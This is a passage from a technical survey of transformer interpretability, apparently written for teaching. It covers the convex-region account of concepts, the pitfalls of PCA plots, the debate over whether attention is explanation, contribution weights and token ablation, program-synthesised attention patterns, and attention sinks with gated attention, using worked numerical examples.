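- After sorting, the archetypes fall into groups that tend to be active together.

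They call this evidence preliminary and note that other structures could produce the same patterns. The straight-line result is especially hard to interpret because a Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex, so it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The result fits the hypothesis only if different tokens use different groups, or if real tokens fill only part of the region. The alternative paths also run through actual tokens, so they could hardly stray far from the data.

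The comparison with the dictionary is also uneven, because the archetypes are fitted to a single image, while the 32,000 concepts have to work for all images. Fel and colleagues also report that the tokens of one image vary along only a few directions, which makes them easier to reconstruct from a few points whatever the shape of the region. As for the groups, Fel and colleagues found no clear block structure in which of the dictionary's concepts were active together.

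Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer don't determine the groups. For example, the hexagon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1) is the Minkowski sum of three line segments, from the origin to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It is also the sum of two triangles, with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1). So the same activations could come from three features with two extremes each or from two features with three extremes each. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it.

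Unlike the directions account, the convex account treats concepts as regions, which implies that pushing an activation towards a concept should have the strongest effect at the archetype and a weaker effect beyond it. Fel and colleagues point out that such interventions often stop working when they are too strong. But a very large push could also fail under the directions account, because the model has never processed such vectors.

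*From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies a related idea to language models by dividing activation space into many local regions, each with its own few directions of variation. Directions still describe activations within each region, but the same directions need not work everywhere.

### What a two-dimensional plot can hide

All of these pictures leave out dimensions, except the plots of the minimal transformer. Luger and colleagues warn that PCA can mislead in two ways. Behaviours may form separate clusters along high-variance directions that don't affect the attention scores, or they may be separable only in dimensions that the plot omits. They therefore use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to test them.

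A small example shows both problems. Suppose a head has four keys, (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and every query is a multiple of (0, 1). The first principal component is the horizontal axis, which accounts for 99 per cent of the variance. A plot along this axis shows two clusters, at 10 and −10. These clusters make no difference to attention, because for a given query a key's score depends only on its second entry, which the plot doesn't show.

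The result also depends on the head's internal coordinates. If we divide the first entry of every key by 100 and multiply the first entry of every query by 100, the scores stay the same. The keys become (0.1, 1), (0.1, −1), (−0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1), and the first principal component is now the vertical axis, so the same head appears to sort its keys by the second entry. Plots of the vectors that a head adds to the stream don't have this particular problem, because those vectors are the same in both versions.

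Averaging before plotting can also hide variation. Each point on Gurnee and colleagues' counting curve is the average of the activations of many tokens with the same count. The activations of single tokens are more scattered, and probes trained to predict the count from them were typically off by about five characters.

Similar ripples can also arise without text or line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled all the others, and the points settled into a similar rippled curve.

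## Experiments that remove tokens to test attention weights

A plot of attention weights leaves out the value vectors, yet researchers have often read such plots as explanations. If a model that classifies film reviews gives "waste" a large weight, that doesn't prove the word made the model call the review negative. To find out whether a token matters, we have to change its weight or its value and see what happens to the prediction.

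### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading of attention on tasks such as text classification and question answering. Most of their models were recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text word by word, with one attention step on top. The network turns each word t into a vector hₜ, and attention averages these vectors. For a yes-or-no question, the prediction is essentially

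ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ) = σ(Σₜ αₜ(θ · hₜ))

where θ is a learned vector and σ turns a number into a probability.

They first compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word. The rank correlation (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation) was about 0.44 on film reviews and between 0.07 and 0.21 on newsgroup posts. With a network that processes each word separately, the correlations on the same two datasets rose to between 0.67 and 0.79. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes information about neighbouring words into each hₜ, so a weight on one word is partly a weight on its neighbours. Stream vectors in the later layers of a transformer are mixed in the same way.

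Next, they changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. For many texts, the weights they found emphasised entirely different words. But when a model had concluded from a hospital record that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, perhaps because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

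The formula makes the general result less surprising, because the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the numbers θ · hₜ. If these numbers are 3, 1 and −1 for three words, putting all the weight on the middle word gives an average of 1, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made a similar point in *Attention is not not Explanation*, noting that an average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so there are many ways to combine them into the same single number.

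Wiegreffe and Pinter objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. A real attention layer computes its weights for every text with the same parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained "adversarial" models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, although the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

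They then tested whether the alternative weights were any use to another model. They imposed them on a simple network that processes each word separately, and compared the results with other sources of weights. The scores are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
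| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on anaemia, the original weights were much more useful than the adversarial ones. So the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task, even though the original model could have made the same predictions with other weights.

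Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the datasets were poor tests, because we learn little from changing the attention weights of a model that barely needs attention. On one set of news articles, forcing the recurrent model to weight all words equally lowered its F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

The two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing and confirmed that alternative weights exist, but argued that attention could still provide *an* explanation, if not the only one. Jain and Wallace accepted that gradients are not a ground truth and that a trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

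### Including the length of the value

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) studied transformers and included the value vectors, which the dispute had left aside. They proposed measuring each token by the length of αⱼṽⱼ instead of by αⱼ alone, where ṽⱼ = W_O W_V xⱼ is the token's value after the output matrix. This length is exactly how far the head's output moves if we set that token's value to zero and keep the weights the same.

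In BERT, a model that uses context on both sides of each word, separator tokens often received large weights but had short vectors, so they added little to the weighted average. Rare words tended to have longer vectors than common ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Attention weights hardly depended on how common a word was.

In a German–English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues also tried to work out from attention which German word corresponds to each English word, and compared the results with human annotations. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8 per cent. Choosing the one with the longest weighted vector reduced it to 25.0 per cent.

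### Contribution weights

Lengths can't show whether two vectors reinforce or cancel each other. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore project each weighted value onto the head's output o:

cⱼ = o · (αⱼṽⱼ) / |o|² = αⱼ × (|ṽⱼ| / |o|) × cos(ṽⱼ, o)

The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length of the value and its alignment with the output. The tokens' contributions sum to one, because the weighted values add up to o and o · o / |o|² = 1. A contribution is negative when the token's value points away from the output.

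To apply this to the three-token example from earlier, suppose that W_O preserves lengths and angles, so we can keep working in the plane. The output (2.30, 0.98) has length 2.50:

| Token | Value | Attention weight | Relative length | Cosine with output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 0.665 | 1.60 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 0.245 | 1.60 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 3 | (−4, 0) | 0.090 | 1.60 | −0.92 | −0.13 |

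All three values have the same length, so the measure of Kobayashi and colleagues would rank the tokens in the same order as the attention weights. The contributions show that the third token opposes the other two. If we set its value to zero, the output grows from 2.50 to 2.84.

These numbers depend on the output matrix. If it writes along (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which are 60 degrees apart, the first two values partly reinforce each other and the contributions become 0.87, 0.25 and −0.12. The measure uses values after the output matrix is applied, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside the head.

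Contributions are harder to interpret when values nearly cancel. Suppose there are two tokens, each with weight 0.5, and their values are the single numbers 4 and −3.9. The output is 0.05, so the contributions, as fractions of the output, are 40 and −39.

Cunningham and Cirone also define a whole-layer version that projects each weighted value onto the sum of all the heads' outputs. These contributions sum to one over all heads and tokens together, so they also reflect how much each head adds to the layer's output.

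### Removing tokens from four language models

To test the measure, Cunningham and Cirone removed tokens in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For each head, they scored each token by its average importance over the positions that can attend to it. They then set the values of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, so each layer's input was already altered by the removals in earlier layers.

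A good measure should pass both versions of the test. Removing the tokens it ranks highest should raise perplexity sharply, and removing those it ranks lowest should do little harm. They compared four measures:

- the attention weight
- the weight multiplied by the length of the value
- that product divided by the length of the layer's output
- the size of the layer-wide contribution, ignoring its sign

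On GSM8K, ranking tokens by contribution worked best for every model and at every removal rate, and ranking them by attention weight worked worst overall. Adding alignment brought the largest improvement. The order was much the same on FineWeb-Edu, except for a deviation in DeepSeek-7B when the highest-ranked tokens were removed. Ranking tokens across all layers at once gave less stable results, but contributions still worked best in most conditions. Llama also stayed accurate on question-answering tests through more removals when the tokens to keep were chosen by contribution.

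These results exclude attention sinks, which Cunningham and Cirone identified by their close alignment with the beginning-of-text token's vector. When sinks could also be removed, removing the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse immediately. The test counts a token as important if removing it damages the model, so by that standard sinks are important, and attention weights ranked them highly. Cunningham and Cirone instead treat the result as a failure of attention weights, because sinks have little semantic content. The advantage of contributions is therefore clearest for ordinary tokens.

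To see why attention and contribution differ, Cunningham and Cirone measured how much of the variance in layer-wide contributions each combination of factors explains. For tokens after the first in Llama-3.1-8B, they found:

| Factors multiplied together | FineWeb-Edu | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Weight and relative length | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| Weight and alignment | 83.4% | 86.3% |
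| Relative length and alignment | 2.1% | 2.6% |

The first token's contribution hardly depends on its attention weight. For ordinary tokens, a large weight is usually necessary for a large contribution but doesn't guarantee one. The average cosine between a value and the layer's output was about 0.01, so a typical value is almost as likely to point away from the output as towards it.

All three factors together would explain 100 per cent of the variance by definition, even in a network with random weights. The table therefore shows which factors vary in a way that affects the measure, but not whether the measure picks out the tokens that matter for predictions. Evidence for that has to come from the removal tests.

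### What setting a value to zero does

Setting a value to zero is only one way to remove a token. We could instead mask the token before the softmax, so that the remaining weights grow to fill the gap. Masking the third token in the example gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269 and moves the output to (2.92, 1.08). In general, masking token j changes the output by

αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ) × (o − ṽⱼ)

If a token's value equals the output, masking the token has no effect, however large its weight. Setting that value to zero instead removes a share αⱼ of the output. An earlier measure used the distance between a token's value and the output. Cunningham and Cirone object that a distance can't distinguish support from opposition, but the formula shows that distance matters when tokens are removed by masking.

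Zero is also not a neutral value. Adding (100, 0) to all three values in the example only adds the constant (100, 0) to the output, which a bias in a later layer could cancel. Yet the contributions change from 0.98, 0.15 and −0.13 to 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08, which are close to the attention weights. The third token no longer appears to oppose the output, although the differences between the values have not changed.

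Like other interventions, zeroing can also produce vectors unlike any the model normally processes. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) note that replacing part of a model's computation deletes information but may also insert misleading information, an effect they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that least harms the model's performance.

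They tried this on whole attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did only 11.1 per cent as much damage as replacing it with zero. Neither constant contains any information about the sentence, so the other 88.9 per cent of the damage from zeroing must come from spoofing. The figure might be quite different for the values of single tokens, but it shows that zeroing a component can greatly exaggerate its importance.

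Results based on zeroing can still be right. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed groups of heads and MLPs by zeroing them, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with average values instead of zeros. Cunningham and Cirone's comparison is also fairer than a single removal would be, because it tested every measure with the same kind of intervention. But spoofing could affect the measures unequally, because they select different tokens. Repeating the tests with average values would help to settle this.

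### What later layers read

Contributions measure each token along the direction of the output, but a later layer may use a different direction. Suppose a neuron takes the dot product of the example's output with (0, 1). The result is 0.98, which comes entirely from the second token, even though that token's contribution is only 0.15 and the first token's is 0.98.

We can deal with this by replacing the output o with the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the head's output would raise the final score fastest. Each token's importance is then

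αⱼ (g · ṽⱼ)

This is the same as multiplying the attention weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight, because raising αⱼ alone moves the output along ṽⱼ. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a 2019 experiment by Serrano and Smith, who removed words until a classifier changed its decision. Ranking words by attention combined with its gradient predicted their importance better than ranking them by attention alone.

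*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) applies a similar formula to language models. Huang and Chan use the gradient of the next token's score, soften the attention weights and discard negative values. They also point out that some earlier removal tests were flawed because they removed different amounts of text for different measures. On film reviews, one such test kept an average of 80 words for random scores but only 17 for attention weights. Cunningham and Cirone avoid this problem by removing the same fraction of tokens for every measure.

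With the amount of text held equal, Huang and Chan's method had the best average score for finding words whose removal changes the prediction. In one of their two models, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.77 for last-layer attention and 0.78 for random scores. In the other, all the methods, including random scores, scored between 0.49 and 0.52. No method was clearly best when the test was to keep the important words and remove the rest.

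Gradients have a weakness too, because they describe the effect of a small change and removing a token is a large one. Different ways of tracing importance back through a model can also give different results. Li and Subramani compared two automatic methods for finding the heads and MLPs that matter for a task, and the selected sets had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Cunningham and Cirone didn't include a gradient-based measure in their comparison, so it is unclear whether the head's own output is a better reference direction than the gradient.

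### Replacing attention weights with short programs

Another way to test attention weights is to replace the whole pattern with a simpler one and see whether the model still works. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports an early example in a note published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In small two-layer models, his group took a head that attends mainly to the previous token and made it attend only to that token. This recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. For an induction head, a simple rule recovered about 65 per cent, and a rule that also matched longer sequences recovered another 10 percentage points.

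In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) automated the search for such rules. They gave a language model a summary of one head's attention weights on simple stories and asked it for a Python function that would predict the weights from the text alone. The function can use a grammatical parser, but not the head's queries or keys. They produced one function for each of 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150.

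A program's score is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights for each pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger ones. In the three-token example, a program that put all the weight on the first token would score 0.665 / (1 + 0.245 + 0.090), or about 0.50, even though that token has the largest real weight.

The program that best fitted a head was rarely the one written for it. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, a program written for another head fitted better in 99.9 per cent of cases. Choosing the best program from the whole collection gave average scores of 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for a Llama model with three billion weights. An appendix gives lower averages of 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama. Many heads therefore share a few general patterns. In GPT-2, a large proportion of heads attend mainly to the first token.

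Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with some heads' attention weights replaced by programs, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16 per cent on average. Scores on question-answering tests didn't fall significantly until the researchers had replaced 30 to 40 per cent of the heads.

In one control experiment, replacing heads with programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by over 1,000 per cent within the first 5 to 10 per cent of heads, which was worse than removing the same heads. So the weights matter, at least in that a badly wrong pattern does great harm. Removing heads, the other control, was worse than using the right programs in GPT-2 and Llama, but in TinyLlama the two were indistinguishable for roughly the first quarter of heads. On the question-answering tests, they were also nearly the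 same until about a third of TinyLlama's heads and half of GPT-2's had been replaced or removed. Hayes and colleagues say that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30 to 40 per cent of heads, but removing many of these heads would have given much the same test results.

The programs describe where a head attends without using geometry, and a person can read and edit them, but they replace only the attention weights. The model still computes the values and multiplies them by W_O, so two heads with the same program can add very different vectors to the residual stream. The score also counts all attention equally, even when the attended token contributes nothing. A program that always chooses the first token can therefore fit a head almost perfectly and still miss the few cases where the head does something useful.

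## Why heads attend to tokens they barely use

Many language models place a special marker called BOS ("beginning of sequence") before every text. The marker contains no information about what follows. Yet Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token of Llama-3.1-8B's input receives 71 per cent of the attention, averaged over heads, layers and positions. Its average contribution weight, which takes the value vectors into account, is only 0.14. A token like this, with a large attention weight but little relevant content, is called an attention sink.

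Sinks are common. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads. BERT's separator tokens are also sinks, and in vision transformers the sinks are often patches of plain background.

The usual explanation is that softmax weights sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add must still average some values. Suppose the available values are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). Every average of them lies in the triangle with these corners. The point of that triangle nearest the origin is (2, 2), so the head's output has a length of at least 2.8, whatever the query. Adding a fourth token with the value (0, 0) lets the head output almost nothing by giving that token 99 per cent of the weight. Values that point in opposite directions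 could also cancel, but the weights would then have to suit the values in each text.

We can check this explanation against a theorem, small trained models and large ones, which is rare for a claim about attention.

### A task that one head can't solve without a sink

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) based a task on heads that researchers had found in trained models. For example, one head in Gemma 7B acts on apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

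In the task, each text starts with BOS and contains one trigger token at a random later position. Three entries of each token's vector mark the token as BOS, trigger or ordinary. The remaining entries (at least two) are random, except in BOS, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens after BOS, including the trigger itself. Everywhere else it must output zero.

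The main theorem concerns a single softmax head. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every model whose worst error is at most η will, with probability at least 1 − δ, give BOS a weight of at least 1 − ε at every position except the trigger.

In the proof, b, z and t are the vectors of BOS, an ordinary token and the trigger, and V is the OV matrix.

1. At the first position the head can attend only to BOS, so it outputs Vb. The target is zero, so Vb has a length of at most η.
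2. In a text that starts with b and z, the output at z is a weighted average of Vb and Vz, and its length is also at most η. If z gives itself a weight of γ, then γ|Vz| is at most 2η.
3. Suppose the theorem is false, so that γ stays above some fixed level for a sizeable set of tokens even as η shrinks. Then V must send all those tokens almost to zero. Because the content is continuous, the set includes two tokens z and z′ that differ by a fixed amount in one content entry and agree in all the others.
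4. Now put each of them before a trigger. The correct outputs are (z + t)/2 and (z′ + t)/2, which differ by (z − z′)/2. But Vb, Vz and Vz′ are all nearly zero, so both actual outputs are nearly multiples of Vt. With two or more content entries, we can choose the entry in which z and z′ differ so that the difference doesn't lie along Vt. At least one output is then wrong by a fixed amount, which contradicts the assumption that η shrinks.

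Longer texts reduce to short ones like these, because removing other tokens can only raise the weight of the ones that remain.

The first step also forces the sink's value to be nearly zero, so the theorem describes a sink that adds almost nothing to the output. This follows largely from the task, which requires a zero output at the first position.

To test whether the sum-to-one rule is responsible, Ran-Milo replaced softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens after BOS. A head can then solve the task exactly without ever giving BOS any weight. At the trigger, it gives every token after BOS a score of 1, which produces the average. At all other positions, every score is zero, so the output is zero.

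Training gave the same contrast. On texts of 16 tokens, a single softmax head learned to put nearly all its weight on BOS everywhere except at the trigger. A model with ReLU attention, trained with the same settings, solved the task about as accurately but put almost no weight on BOS.

The theorem is much weaker for a stack of layers, guaranteeing only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. Both versions also assume one head per layer, and a second head can make sinks unnecessary. For example, head A can copy every token except BOS, which it maps to zero, while head B uses the negative of A's OV matrix. At ordinary positions, both heads weight all the available tokens equally, so their outputs cancel. At the trigger, head A averages the tokens after BOS, while head B attends to BOS and adds nothing. This layer solves the task to any desired accuracy, and neither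 head has a sink at any position the theorem covers.

Ran-Milo's trained models with two or four heads per layer still developed sinks, although one head in the larger model gave BOS almost no weight. Training seems to favour sinks in models with several heads, even where softmax allows an alternative.

### Positions with nothing to read

If heads use sinks when they have nothing to add, a model that needs few outputs should have weaker sinks. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) tested this prediction in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, using models with about a million weights. The models had to find the value paired with a given key in a 96-token text that was mostly filler.

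The first token received 31.6 per cent of the attention on average when the model was trained to predict the next token at every position as well as the final answer, and 4.9 per cent when it was trained on the final answer alone. Rizwan and colleagues compare these figures with an even share of 1 per cent, but perfectly even attention would give the first token about 4.4 per cent on average, because early positions can attend to only a few tokens. Training on the final answer alone therefore left practically no sink.

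In single trial runs, the first token's share of attention also rose from 9.5 per cent when 15 per cent of the filler positions were random to 43.8 per cent when half were. Random tokens can't be predicted from the context, so more of them means more positions where a head has nothing to contribute.

These results fit the explanation well, but the models were poor at their task. Both versions found the right value about a third of the time, while picking a random value from the text would have been right a quarter of the time.

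### Sinks that do nothing

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call a sink with a value near zero a "NOP", after the processor instruction for "no operation". They prove a lemma about how small this value has to be. Suppose the sink's weight is at least 1 − ε, the output's length is at most δ, and no value is longer than V_max. Then the sink's value v satisfies

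|v| ≤ (δ + εV_max) / (1 − ε)

The sink's weighted value equals the output minus the weighted values of all the other tokens. Those tokens have a total weight of at most ε, so the sum of their weighted values has length at most εV_max. The sink's weighted value therefore has length at most δ + εV_max, and dividing by its weight gives the bound.

The lemma is informative only for strong sinks. If V_max = 4 and δ = 0.1, a sink with 99 per cent of the weight can have a value of length at most 0.14. At 70 per cent, which is close to the average in Llama-3.1-8B, the limit is 1.86, nearly half the length of the longest value. The lemma also assumes that the output is small, so it can't show that trained heads use sinks to make it small.

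In a small-model experiment, Fesser and colleagues trained an attention head on random vectors and chose one fixed direction. The head had to output zero for tokens whose dot product with that direction was positive and copy all other tokens, so a head that was always inactive would fail. In every run they tested, training produced a sink whose value vector was close to zero. One singular value of the QK matrix also became much larger than the rest, which suggests that a single direction in the input determined when the head attended to the sink.

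Fesser and colleagues found this kind of sink in large vision transformers, along with a second kind that they call broadcast sinks. In the largest version of DINOv2, many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Sinks in later layers had value vectors of ordinary length and were called broadcast sinks because they added nearly the same vector at every position.

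They then edited the values and compared the effects on the model's final image-patch vectors:

| Edit | NOP-like sinks | Broadcast-like sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | little change | large change |
| Use the sink's value from another image | little change | fairly small change |
| Use the value of an ordinary token | larger change | large change |
| Block attention to the sink | larger change | large change |

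For NOP-like sinks, this is good causal evidence that the head needs a token to put its weight on but doesn't need any information from that token. In a small model that Fesser and colleagues trained to share information between tokens, a broadcast sink passed on the content of a particular token. Surprisingly, in the pretrained models, a value from another image worked almost as well as the original, so what these sinks add seems to be mostly the same for all images.

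### Sinks that oppose other tokens

Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks in Llama-3.1-8B do more than absorb attention weight. The first token's value has an average cosine of about −0.2 with the values of other tokens, while those values have an average cosine of about +0.2 with each other. The sink's value therefore tends to point away from a direction the other values share.

They also looked at how the length of a head's output depends on the sink's weight α. Let s be the sink's value and w the average of the other values, weighted by their shares of the remaining attention. The output is αs + (1 − α)w, so its squared length is

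α²|s|² + 2α(1 − α)(s · w) + (1 − α)²|w|²

As α goes from 0 to 1, the output moves along the line segment from w to s. It is shortest where that segment passes closest to the origin, at

α = (|w|² − s · w) / |w − s|²

or at α = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Cunningham and Cirone treat |w| and s · w as constants for each head and find that this describes the measured lengths well.

For an example with a cosine of −0.2, take w = (4, 0) and s = (−0.2, 0.98), which has length one. The formula puts the minimum at α = 0.90:

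| Sink weight | Output | Length | Length if the sink's value were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.90, 0.49) | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | (1.06, 0.69) | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | (0.22, 0.88) | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 1 | (−0.20, 0.98) | 1.00 | 0 |

Cunningham and Cirone attribute the intermediate minimum to the opposing directions. But by their formula, the minimum falls below α = 1 whenever |s|² is greater than s · w. A perpendicular sink value such as (0, 1) also meets this condition and puts the minimum at α = 0.94, so opposing directions are sufficient for an intermediate minimum but not necessary.

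The last column shows another difficulty, which is that above a weight of about 0.62, a value of zero would give a shorter output than the opposing value. At a weight of 0.7, the opposing value reduces the output's component along w from 1.20 to 1.06 but adds a perpendicular component of 0.69. The sink's contribution weight here is 0.20, which explains how a sink can oppose the other values and still have a positive average contribution, as it does in Llama.

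Cunningham and Cirone suggest that the sink is useful because it reduces the head's output along the shared direction. A head gives small weights to many tokens, and because their values point partly in the same direction, they add up to an unwanted drift, which the sink would partly cancel. As evidence, they plot the outputs of one head with a cone around the shared direction that contains 90 per cent of the non-sink values. The shortest outputs lie outside the cone, but they all move inside when the sink's value is set to zero. This move is nearly guaranteed, because without the sink each output is a scaled-down weighted average of the other values, most of which lie in the cone, and averages of vectors in a convex cone stay in the cone.

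Their intervention is stronger evidence. They gradually shrank the first token's value to zero in layers 2 to 30, and perplexity rose steadily. If the sink were purely passive, this should have had little effect. But the rise doesn't show that the damage came from losing drift cancellation. In a decoder-only model, BOS can attend only to itself, so its value in each head is the same for every text. The sink therefore adds a fixed vector multiplied by its attention weight, and later layers may have come to depend on it like a bias. Spoofing, the problem with zeroing described earlier, could also account for some of the damage.

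### How far the two accounts conflict

The accounts are geometrically compatible, because a sink's value can be both short and opposite in direction to the other values. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.9 and the other values average (4, 0). A sink value of about (−0.44, 0) makes the output zero, and its length is the maximum that Fesser and colleagues' lemma allows. If a head's weight on the sink never reaches 1, the best sink value may well be a short, opposing one.

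The two results conflict on whether the value can be removed without doing harm. Setting it to zero had little effect in the vision models' NOP-like sinks but raised perplexity in Llama. But Fesser and colleagues had selected sinks with short values, while Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value across 29 layers without separating different kinds of sink. Some of Llama's sinks could be broadcast sinks, where Fesser and colleagues also found that zeroing the value does harm. Grouping Llama's heads by the length of the sink's value and zeroing each group separately would show whether the two results really conflict. Replacing the value with one of the same length but a random direction would test whether the opposing direction matters.

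### Gates after attention

If heads need sinks because they can't output zero, giving them a direct way to output zero should make sinks unnecessary. Ran-Milo points out that the proof covers any attention method whose weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount, as long as adding tokens never raises the existing weights. A gate can bring that total arbitrarily close to zero, so the proof doesn't cover gated attention.

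Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's average r by numbers between 0 and 1:

r′ = σ(W_g x) ⊙ r

Here x is the normalised stream vector at the current position, W_g is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. They trained several versions of a language model with 15 billion weights on 400 billion tokens:

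| Gate | Attention to the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Separate for each head and entry | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One number for each head | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| Applied to the values before averaging | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| The same for every input | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head can reduce its own output almost to zero at each position. A gate shared across heads can't close one head while another is needed. A gate on the values depends on the attended token, so it can't switch a head off for one query and on for another. A gate that never falls below 0.5 can at most halve the output. This pattern is the best evidence from a large model that sinks help heads output almost nothing.

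Removing the sink doesn't explain most of the improvement in perplexity. The shared gate left a large sink, yet its perplexity was almost the same as that of the gate with one value per head. Qiu and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit comes from the nonlinear step between W_V and W_O, which otherwise combine into one low-rank matrix.

A gate with one number per head only moves the output towards the origin, while a gate with a separate number for each entry can also change the output's direction. Because the second kind acts on each entry separately, we can no longer change a head's value coordinates freely, as we could in standard attention.

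Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, ask whether the gate weakens sinks more than it weakens everything else. A first-token sink adds αᵢ₁v₁ at each position i, so its contribution over all positions is a rank-one matrix. They prove that the gate never makes such a component larger. This holds for any rank-one component, because the gate's numbers never exceed 1, so the proof doesn't show that the gate weakens sinks more than everything else.

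Kim and colleagues measured how much of the squared size of different components the gate kept in a gated Qwen model with about a billion weights. It kept 4.7 per cent for components closely aligned with sinks and 4.4 per cent for the others. The gate kept less of the sink-aligned components only after each output entry was rescaled to a standard size, when it kept 74 per cent for them and 94.5 per cent for the others. Replacing each gate by its average over the entries almost removed this difference, so the difference depends on how the gate varies from entry to entry.

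Gates can also reduce one kind of sink while increasing another. When Fesser and colleagues trained vision transformers with a similar gate, NOP-like sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast-like sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. They then added a separate pathway that computes one vector for the whole image and passes it to every position, along with a training penalty on attention outputs that all positions share. Together, these changes reduced broadcast-like sinks to 0.53 per image.

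Using the pathway and penalty without the gate gave the fewest broadcast-like sinks, at 0.04 per image, but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, fell from 60.2 to 54.9 per cent. Adding the gate brought accuracy to 60.6 per cent.

### A learned term in the denominator

A model can also get a gate without a new matrix, by adding a learned term exp(b) to the softmax denominator. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use this method. If Z is the usual denominator, the sum of exp(sₘ) over the available tokens, the new weight of token j is

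exp(sⱼ) / (Z + exp(b)) = αⱼ × Z / (Z + exp(b))

Dividing the top and bottom of the last fraction by Z turns it into 1 / (1 + exp(b − log Z)), which is σ(log Z − b). This number is between 0 and 1 and multiplies every weight, so it also multiplies the head's output. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* gives this proof.

In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, Z is 11.11. Choosing b = 2 gives a gate of 0.60, which shrinks the output from (2.30, 0.98) to (1.38, 0.59).

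We get the same result by adding an imaginary token with a score of b and a value of zero. In the example it takes 40 per cent of the weight. The output is now a weighted average of the real values and the origin, so it lies in their convex hull. For the values (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), the hull grows from a triangle to a square with its fourth corner at (0, 0). A real sink with a value of zero enlarges the hull in the same way, but the model has to create it from an existing token.

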